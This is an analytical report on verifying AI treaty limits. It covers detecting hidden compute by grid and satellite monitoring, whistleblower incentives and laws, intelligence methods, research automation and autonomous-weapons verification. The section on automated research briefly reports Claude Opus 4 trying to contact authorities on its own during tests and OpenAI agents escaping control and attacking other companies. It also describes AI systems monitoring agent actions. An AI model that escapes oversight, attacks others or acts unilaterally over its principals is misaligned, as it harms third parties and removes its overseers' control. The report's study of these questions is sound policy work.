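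The method is weakest for the smallest forbidden runs. Sixteen H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years, so a run just over the limit would need only one or two sites. By the formula, inspectors would have to visit 78 per cent of the possible hosts, or about 91,000 a year, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of two sites. To have the same chance of finding a single site, they would have to visit 95 per cent, or about 112,000 a year. Random inspections could make a very large run spread across many sites risky, but they can do little to enforce the draft treaty's limit.

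Inspectors might not need to aim as high as 95 per cent. In the earlier example, a 63 per cent chance of being stopped in time was enough to deter a developer who saw no danger in the technology. Aiming for 63 per cent would cut the inspections needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP run from about 24,000 a year to 8,600. But inspectors would make some of those discoveries near the end of the two years, when the developer had almost finished. They would also need a higher target if the prize were larger, and Parshall calculates that aiming for 99 per cent takes about 1.4 times as many inspections as aiming for 95.

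Parshall also assumes that inspectors recognise every hidden data centre they visit. If they recognised only half, they would need twice as many visits. The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own electricity, and it uses data on American buildings, so the numbers could be quite different elsewhere.

The most important assumption behind grid monitoring is that inspectors can trust the electricity records. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a company or a small group on its own territory. If the government is running the secret programme, it may also control the electricity company, and foreign inspectors would have little reason to trust the meter readings. Grid monitoring is therefore much more promising against private developers than against state programmes. Satellite monitoring doesn't require the other country's permission, but it is useful mainly for large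 sites.

### The gap between the rules and the search

The draft treaty sets its registration limit at 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites can reliably find only clusters of about 10,000 or more, roughly 625 times that limit. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those above about 100,000. Satellites could help to enforce these bans, but not the licensing requirements that both proposals set at lower thresholds.

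A limit of 16 may still be right. A registration rule can be useful even when inspectors can't find every violation, because most owners will obey it and anyone caught with an unregistered cluster will have no innocent explanation. A limit of 10,000 would be easier to enforce, but developers could then legally do a lot of training without telling anybody.

Better training methods will make the gap more dangerous. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold every year, work that needs 10,000 chips today will need only 16 in

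ln 625 / ln 6 ≈ 3.6 years.

If it falls threefold a year, this will take 5.9 years. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of enforcement as the compute needed for a violation falls.

Ansari reports a still more pessimistic argument from the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller, who says that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling all such computing everywhere. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position and accepts that frontier training might become physically undetectable within a decade if training across scattered sites keeps improving.

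Parshall's results are a partial answer, since a developer who scatters a very large run gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting how much memory an unregistered cluster may have, which would restrict the size of the model it could train. If that weren't enough, governments could lower the limit on cluster size, though this would require more intrusive inspections. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent developer might avoid notice. Alternatively, they could give the job to intelligence agencies. Rahman also recommends memory limits, along with chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers.

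### What an unsuccessful search proves

No single method covers every size of site, so inspectors would use several. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites and electricity records complement each other well, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival has a hidden site of a particular size. It searches with three methods, which have a 50, 40 and 30 per cent chance of finding such a site if it exists. If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79 per cent.

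If the search finds nothing, the government should become less suspicious. There was a 20 per cent chance that the site existed, and a 21 per cent chance that the search would miss it if it did. Assuming that the methods never raise a false alarm, the new probability is

(0.2 × 0.21) / (0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8) ≈ 5 per cent.

This is a worthwhile result from three rather mediocre methods, but it depends heavily on their being independent, and the same careful concealment might defeat all of them. If they overlap completely, the two weaker methods find only sites that the best one would have found anyway. The combined chance of detection is then 50 per cent, and an unsuccessful search lowers the suspicion only to 11 per cent. If the rival hides so well that each method has just a 10 per cent chance, even independent methods would together find only 27 per cent of sites.

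| How the methods perform | Chance of finding a site | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with chances of 50, 40 and 30 per cent | 79% | 5% |
| Same chances, but the methods fail together | 50% | 11% |
| Independent, with a 10 per cent chance each | 27% | 15% |

Some dependence between detection methods is unavoidable, because a smaller site both looks more ordinary and uses less power. Repeating a search with the same methods might find a site that was missed by chance, but not one that is too small for those methods to detect.

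The conclusion a government draws from a search also depends on how suspicious it was beforehand. A government that initially put the chance of a hidden site at 50 per cent would still put it at 17 per cent after the most favourable search in the table. A more trusting ally would put it at 5 per cent from the same evidence, and the two might well disagree about whether to stay in the agreement.

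## Finding secret research through people and intelligence

Satellites and electricity records can reveal large clusters of chips, but a few researchers could discover better training methods in an ordinary office with a single rack of chips. Governments would have to find them through informants, spies and interviews, or catch them later, when they tried to use their discoveries on a larger cluster.

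### How much hardware an idea needs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 improvements to pretraining, the first stage of training, that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computation each took to develop. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit on total operations set at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations, though some of these took many chips to test.

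The transformer is the best-known example. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the experiments in their 2017 paper, which they ran on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could repeat them in 28 hours.

These figures leave out failed experiments and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Among improvements that needed significant computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical improvement of this kind in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a whole training run. But researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully and look for ideas that suit small machines. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow research dramatically.

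*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry less about small laboratories. An earlier study had estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, or less than a hundredfold after adding others from the literature. Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more as models grow. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Their largest model was thousands of times smaller than today's leading ones, so the figures for big models are extrapolations.

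Barnett and Gundlach could both be right. An eightfold advantage is easy to notice, so a small secret laboratory could have discovered the transformer, but it would have needed a large training run to get most of the benefit. Small experiments can also mislead researchers. An influential 2020 rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more data was wrong, partly because the models used to derive it were too small. Researchers corrected it in 2022 after larger experiments. A laboratory with few chips would therefore have trouble telling which of its ideas mattered, and would eventually want a bigger cluster.

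### Twenty-eight possible checks

The draft treaty would ban some research as well as large training runs, and Scher lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying such a ban.

| What the checks cover | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations, such as today's AI companies | 12 | automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring of work computers, registration of research plans |
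| Use of declared chips | 5 | review of training code and data, monitoring of what people ask AI models to do |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | protecting secret methods, preventing the theft of models that can do AI research |

Scher ranks the methods by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. Five of them prevent violations or encourage compliance rather than verify it. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding covert projects. Both are well established, while many of the checks on chips still need research.

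### Who would have to keep the secret

Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI, but a secret project would need only some of them. If N people know about a project and each has a chance p of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one of them reports it within t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ

The table shows the result for a project that lasts three years.

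| Each person's yearly chance of reporting | 20 people know | 200 people know | 2,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 45% | over 99% |
| 1 in 15,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 33% |

The bottom row is a guess at the Soviet rate. If 1,000 people understood the purpose of the germ-weapons programme, one important defection in fifteen years is one per 15,000 person-years. The formula overstates inspectors' chances because it treats each person's decision whether to leak as independent, when a project would recruit people who agreed with it. A secret company project with hundreds of staff would probably leak in an open society, but a state project of the same size in a police state might well stay secret.

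Governments can make reporting more attractive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers whistleblowers anonymity, protection from retaliation and 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects using their information. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers the programme a direct model for AI, but the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, is campaigning against what it calls "crippling delays" in it.

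Giving whistleblowers a share of the penalty works when the violator is a company that can pay one. A government running a secret programme won't pay, so other countries would have to fund the reward. They could afford a large one, since $30 million is about a tenth of the price of 10,000 H100s. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which might matter more than money to someone in a police state.

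AI researchers can have a lot to lose. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he was leaving OpenAI in 2024, because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. California's SB 53 pays no rewards to whistleblowers. Its largest fine is $1 million, so even a reward of 30 per cent of that fine would be only $300,000.

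### Whistleblower laws in December 2026

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises the main state and European rules. Congress has not yet passed a federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers.

| Law | Status | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | employees who report violations of the law; those who manage the gravest risks can also report dangers that break no law |
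| EU Whistleblowing Directive | in force | employees whose contracts come under EU law; the EU's AI Office accepts reports online |
| Illinois' SB 315 | takes effect on January 1, 2027 | much the same people as SB 53, and perhaps those who go to the press |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | introduced in May 2025, not passed | AI company staff who report security weaknesses, illegal acts or public dangers |

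California's whistleblower protection has large gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for safety. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they reasonably believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the law.

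A ban would close one of these gaps without any change to SB 53. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws cover only illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. If a state or federal law made the dangerous work a crime, any employee in California who reported it to the authorities would already be protected, and would not have to estimate how many people the work might kill. Californian law would still not protect contractors. Someone inside a classified government programme would be in the worst position, because the government could treat the report as a leak of state secrets.

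Insiders also need to believe that somebody will act on what they say, or they may resign instead of speaking up. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites a survey of staff at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

### Spies, interviews and warrants

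Intelligence agencies can look for secret research without waiting for someone to come forward. They can watch for unusual hiring and chip rentals, intercept messages, and recruit sources among researchers and their acquaintances. They can also notice when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same clue would be weaker in AI today because the leading companies already keep much of their research private.

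IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese AI executives, research leaders, regulators and chip companies, and to warn the government when Chinese work poses an imminent danger. It also wants them to help protect American laboratories from foreign spies. Both proposals are sensible for the United States, but spying is an awkward basis for a treaty because China could not tell whether an American agent in one of its laboratories was checking compliance or stealing methods. Arms treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, but did not protect human spies.

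Interviews are a more open method. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher suggests that inspectors could question AI researchers about their work since the ban began. A researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment, but that would also make it very hard for anyone in a state programme to speak freely.

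Scher would fund research into lie detection to make interviews more useful. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Suppose 200 out of 20,000 researchers are working on a secret project, and a test catches 80 per cent of liars but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag 160 guilty researchers and 1,980 innocent ones. The results might help inspectors decide whom to interview again, but they would be very poor grounds for an arrest.

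Search warrants could produce much better evidence, because researchers usually keep notes and records of their experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of buildings and computers. But inspectors need to know where to search, so warrants would mainly help them follow up tips or suspicious satellite images. The right to search may also go unused, as the right to request challenge inspections has under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

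Police could also pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as customers who want to rent chips for one. This would catch people who accept and make genuine offers harder to trust.

### Checks at declared sites

AI companies could keep running their existing models under the draft treaty, so inspectors would have to check that they weren't also doing forbidden research. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, and Scher suggests doing the same at the riskiest AI organisations. A handful of auditors could not read all the code, so an AI system would read it and report only whether it had found anything forbidden. The auditors would still need a way to verify that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system.

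Scher also wants inspectors to review the code for training runs on monitored clusters. A secret laboratory that found a better method on a few chips would be tempted to use it on one of these clusters, perhaps through a company that looked legitimate. The owner would have to show that every method in the run was already known or irrelevant to advanced AI.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear only at large scale, this check would deny a small laboratory much of the value of its discoveries. But it would not constrain a government with its own hidden cluster of tens of thousands of chips, which satellites might miss.

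### When AI does the research

All methods that rely on people become weaker as AI takes over their work. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, adds that Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The percentage is only a rough guide, because Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how automated each type was.

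OpenAI's agents are improving quickly too. In October they completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, though people at the company still decide what to study and which results to pursue.

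If agents allowed 20 people to do the work of 200, and each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of a report within three years would fall from 45 to 6 per cent. Agents don't resign, claim rewards or ask for asylum, though they might sometimes inform on their developer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 occasionally tried to contact the authorities when tests showed it serious wrongdoing. But this would be unreliable, because a secret developer would control the model's training and its access to the outside world. Agents that escaped control would be more likely to expose a project, as OpenAI's did in July when they attacked other companies.

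A secret project would need chips to run its agents, but Scher thinks running AI models takes relatively few. Even if each member of a team of 20 used 50 H100s, the team would need only 1,000, which is too few for satellites to find reliably.

The secret laboratory might still run short of chips for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better methods improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a developer that automated its research could suddenly develop much better methods but would still need more chips to benefit fully from them. Reality is probably less extreme, since some methods help at every scale.

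At declared sites, automation could help inspectors. Agents work on computers that can record everything they do, and Scher notes that close monitoring of AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. The systems also flag about 100,000 conversations a week for closer examination, and people review around 50 of them. Anthropic is looking for dangerous actions, but inspectors could adapt its approach to look for forbidden research, though they would depend heavily on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

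Scher also wants to prevent anyone from building AI that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. It is too late to do this for existing models. Governments could still try to stop their spread, but Scher doubts that company security could keep out a well-funded state. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. If that is even roughly right, whistleblowers and interviews will be much more useful to a ban starting in the next few years than to one starting in the 2030s.

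### What the checks would cost

Some of these measures would be very intrusive. Researchers might have to work in secure rooms without their phones, on computers that report to inspectors. Software would scan what people typed into AI models, and the models' replies, for signs of forbidden research. That would expose the private questions of a huge number of people who have nothing to do with AI research. Scher warns that bad actors could use these powers for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials could damage legitimate science by using them badly.

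Checks in advance would harm lawful research most. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers register their plans and submit results for review before publication. But scientists often can't predict what their work will lead to, and computer scientists are used to sharing code as they go. Automated reviews could be faster than the ethics reviews in medical research, though a cautious reviewer would still block some harmless work. A researcher might also drop a good idea in medicine because it looked too much like a better way to train AI.

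Baker and colleagues would reduce these burdens by checking only very large projects. This would exempt nearly all academics, but it would also miss the small experiments behind about half of the improvements Barnett studied. A whistleblower programme is a better option because it can cover small projects without anyone having to read everybody's messages. However, it works worst in police states, whose governments would hesitate least to use the more intrusive checks on their own citizens.

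The cost also depends on how many people governments watch. Scher's best estimate is tens of thousands, but including every software engineer and AI chip company employee would raise it to tens of millions. If AI tools eventually let ordinary programmers do frontier research, a government that had agreed to monitor a small group of specialists would face pressure to monitor all programmers.

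## Why autonomous weapons are harder to check

The same drone can leave every choice of target to a remote pilot or pick targets itself, depending on its software. Inspectors could count every drone in an army's stores and still not know whether the army was obeying a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Altmann (2024), a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, accepts in *Verification Is Possible* that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack by itself. But Altmann thinks inspectors could enforce a ban by checking attacks afterwards.

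### Why counting drones proves little

Satellites have a fair chance of finding the sites of the largest AI training runs, but a drone's targeting program runs on a small computer powered by the drone's battery. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that training a model takes much more computing than using it, so limits on computing work best at the training stage. Even the training of a weapon's program may be hard to detect, because a program that recognises tanks in video can be far smaller than a chatbot.

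Lamberth and Scharre also point out that controls on large-scale computing can work even if some chips get past them, because a violator has to collect a great many chips before they are much use. But Altmann estimated in 2024 that about 40 countries already owned armed drones. If one of those countries had secretly written and tested autonomous targeting software, it could install the software on all its drones. Installation, the last part of its breakout time (the time from starting forbidden work to having the forbidden system), might take only days. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control implies that weapons a country can acquire this quickly need very close monitoring.

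Inspectors could ask to read the software, but Altmann expects armed forces to refuse. Even if they agreed, a government could update the program after the inspectors left, as Lamberth and Scharre note. Harack and colleagues are fairly hopeful about checking data centres, but they expect controls on mobile devices to face severe political obstacles. Governments have an obvious reason to resist such controls on weapons, since a faulty or dishonest monitoring device on a drone could give away a military position, whereas one in a data centre might leak commercial secrets.

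A ban could avoid the software problem by covering something visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could forbid all small armed drones, whatever their software can do. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because it was easier to check for a missile than for a nuclear warhead inside it. Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the attachment points under a wing. But he thinks it is too late for such a ban, because too many countries have armed drones and won't give them up.

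### Proving that a person gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, begin with the familiar worry that a country that breaks a ban may gain an advantage in war over one that keeps it. Their solution leaves the software alone. Every army would have to keep evidence that a person ordered each attack by an uncrewed weapon. As Altmann describes it, the system works like this:

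1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander responsible. The recording starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to attack.
2. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
3. Computers at both ends calculate a fingerprint of their records and add the time. The control station also sends its fingerprint to the weapon, which stores it as proof that the two were in contact.
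4. An international inspectorate collects the fingerprints, either on regular visits or over a secure connection. The army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the inspectorate asks for some of them and recalculates the fingerprints.

These fingerprints, the same kind that inspectors might use in data centres, would let the inspectorate notice if an army later edited a recording. A weapon that destroys itself when it attacks would send its data to the control station first.

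This approach deals well with an army's refusal to share its code, because inspectors never ask for it. The army can also change its software as often as it likes during a war, since inspectors check the attack and not the program. Altmann says armies already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so the additional cost would be negligible.

Inspectors wouldn't need to watch every recording. Suppose one registered attack in 100 had no genuine human order behind it, and the recording would always reveal this. Inspectors who asked for 300 recordings at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, by the formula for missing chips.

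But fingerprints can't show that an army recorded all its attacks. Inspectors would need evidence from elsewhere, and Altmann suggests collecting witness statements and searching the internet. Suppose an army makes 5,000 drone attacks a day, or one every 17 seconds on average. Inspectors who have only wreckage and a date may have to ask for all 5,000 recordings, but if a bystander's video gives the time of the strike to the minute, they need only three or four to check for a match.

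The wreckage may contain further evidence. Kallenborn (2025), a researcher at King's College London, also recommends checking after the event, using investigators' methods for examining drones. Altmann adds that some violations might be visible on the battlefield, for instance if weapons reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm split into more groups than the army had operators to control.

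Delay is a more serious weakness. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the American official Paul Nitze's well-known standard that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Altmann's inspectors might wait up to about a year for a recording. A country could win a three-month war with autonomous weapons before anyone asked to see the evidence, and a country that was losing might not care what inspectors found later.

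The system also depends on a radio link, and one of the main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons is that enemies can jam such links. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that autonomous weapons could in theory keep working without a signal. Under the proposed rule, a drone that lost contact before its operator had chosen a target would not be allowed to fire, so commanders would lose the weapon when autonomy would have been most useful.

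A person can also give the order without exercising much judgment. An operator might approve every target the computer suggests after a one-second glance. The recording would show what the operator looked at and for how long, but the treaty would have to specify how much attention is enough.

*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* proposes routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases in addition to the recordings. Gubrud and Altmann also expect national intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to be a strategic threat. They argue that together these measures would make cheating too risky to be worth the "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". Those benefits look less hypothetical after several years of drone warfare in Ukraine. Altmann says in a more recent article that the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how countries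 might cheat. I would put more weight on that caveat than on the article's confident title.

### Looking inside the weapon

In a CSET report, Mittelsteadt proposes letting inspectors read a small part of a weapon's software. A drone has subsystems for tasks such as navigation, communication, targeting and firing. The owner would keep the secret ones in "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that AI controls everything there. The firing subsystem would be in a "verification zone", where inspectors could read the code and trace where commands come from. The weapon would pass if commands to fire could come only from a source that inspectors had traced back to a person, and fail if any could come from a quarantine zone.

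Mittelsteadt compares this to an iPhone. Apple would be much more willing to show inspectors the code for the flashlight than the whole operating system. The comparison understates the difficulty a little, because a weapon's firing controls are more sensitive than a flashlight. Manufacturers might also have to redesign weapons in which the targeting computer is connected directly to the trigger. Inspectors would also need to examine the separate software at the control station used by the person giving the order.

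An inspection only shows what the software was like that day. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests keeping a fingerprint of the approved code, so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has changed it. A sensor on the weapon could also measure the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run and flag unexpected patterns. Lamberth and Scharre also mention storing the approved code in memory that nobody can rewrite.

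| Check | If the software changes in wartime | Military code that inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of attacks | still works, but the results come months later | none |
| Verification zones | the inspection is out of date | the firing controls |
| Fingerprints of approved code | reveal the change at the next inspection, if there is one | enough to approve the original |
| Radiation sensors | might reveal the change immediately | enough to approve the original |
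| Permanent memory | the army has to replace the part | enough to approve the original |
| Ban on a visible type of weapon | makes no difference | none |

Armies have good reasons to change their software during a war, such as overcoming a new kind of jamming, so a sensor that reported every change would raise many false alarms. Lamberth and Scharre worry that an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could convince other governments that the treaty had collapsed. Combining two of the proposals might help, by putting only the firing controls in permanent memory and letting engineers update everything else. But nobody has shown that this would work in a real weapon, and Mittelsteadt describes the report as "a list of possibilities, not answers".

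### Which weapons bans have held

Some bans have lasted without inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre compare attempts to limit weapons over more than a century and conclude that governments weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but they are also much more useful to the countries that own them. As a result, most countries have given up chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach.

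Fear of retaliation matters more than a treaty's legal status. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The 1925 Geneva Protocol shows how this fear can support a ban. It prohibited the use of poison gas but not its possession, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if others broke it. In the Second World War, the main powers held large stocks of gas but did not use it on the battlefields of Europe. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

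Simple rules have also lasted better than complicated ones. Before the First World War, governments had banned gas only when fired in projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres and stayed technically within the rule. In 1940 Britain and Germany were both avoiding attacks on each other's cities until German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed.

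The closest precedent for autonomous weapons may be the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. It forbids armies to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but doesn't limit a laser's power or require inspections. Lamberth and Scharre judge it successful so far. However, armies have many other ways to disable a soldier, so they gave up very little.

Lamberth and Scharre also count the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions as successes. Neither has formal inspections, though members must be open about destroying their stocks. This verdict now looks generous, because the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Those five countries left openly, so formal inspections would not have kept them in.

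### Would a ban on use survive?

The Geneva Protocol suggests that a ban on use can survive even when each side knows the other has the weapon. A ban on using autonomous weapons might therefore not require proof that nobody was developing them. Each country might keep the software ready but not use it, for fear that its enemy would use the same kind of weapon.

That kind of restraint depends on knowing when the enemy has broken the rule. Soldiers notice poison gas, and doctors can diagnose laser injuries, but the victims of a drone attack usually can't tell whether a person or a computer chose them. A violation might therefore bring no retaliation, while a false suspicion could start a cycle of real violations. The recordings that Gubrud and Altmann propose would especially help an innocent army, which could use them to prove that its operators had given the orders. Altmann suggests that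 countries could start keeping these recordings before there is a treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the fingerprints.

A ban on use would probably be fairly strong in peacetime and in small wars, when governments have more to lose from being caught than from giving up a weapon. It would be weak in a long war between well-matched armies, especially if jamming made remotely piloted drones useless. Better evidence about development would give other countries some warning but would do little to reduce the temptation to use the weapons once the war had started.

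Some governments and campaigners want a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on weapons that target people "by design or in practice" and on systems whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Armies could then keep automatic defences against missiles, so they would give up less by obeying the ban. The landmine treaty makes a similar distinction, prohibiting mines designed to be set off by people but allowing those designed for vehicles.

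Narrowing the ban this way wouldn't make it much easier to verify. An anti-vehicle mine differs physically from an anti-personnel one, but an army might turn a drone that hunts tanks into one that hunts soldiers by changing its software. Investigators could see that a drone had hit a person, but they would still have to find out whether an operator or the software had chosen the target. A rule against small armed drones would be easier to check, but it would also ban remotely piloted weapons that armies now rely on.

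### The talks in Geneva

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the blinding-laser ban, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026 more than 70 countries considered the experts' text a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

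Support was even stronger in the wider United Nations. On October 29, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee to move to negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote could not override the consensus rule in Geneva.

The convention's review conference opened on November 16 and ended early on Saturday, November 21. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes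 for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The legal news site Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Edwards puts the campaign's count of supporters at 130, which may include positions countries took outside the conference. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

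The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Neither objection is about secret cheating. Altmann noted in 2024 that verification played surprisingly little part in the debate, and he warns that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. Better inspections might remove that pretext but wouldn't persuade a government that wants the weapons.

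Løvold thinks supporters should now pursue a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could probably agree on stronger rules there, but the United States and Russia would be free to stay out. Getting states to accept inspections would be hard in any forum. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

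### Weapons already in use

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships, has an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles. Altmann would exempt such systems from a ban. Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, can circle over an area and dive at enemy radars when it detects their signals. Both weapons target a distinctive kind of machine, which is easier than telling a soldier from a civilian.

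The evidence about newer weapons is less clear. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that these could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target. Altmann says only that early autonomous models "may have been used" in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023. Asia Times reported in September 2026 that one-way attack drones can already select their targets, but this doesn't prove that an army has used that ability.

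By November 2026, activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in combat in a few places but were not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This is probably the best available summary, though activists aren't neutral observers. The extent of these drones' use is still uncertain after years of heavily filmed warfare, which shows how hard it would be to police a ban from the outside.

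Governments are much less secretive about developing these weapons. In its 2025 national security strategy, the United States promises to dominate the field, and in January 2026 the Pentagon issued a plan to speed up its use of AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China has shown new uncrewed weapons at a military parade and tested several drone swarms. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes China's work on a large aircraft that can carry 100 autonomous drones.

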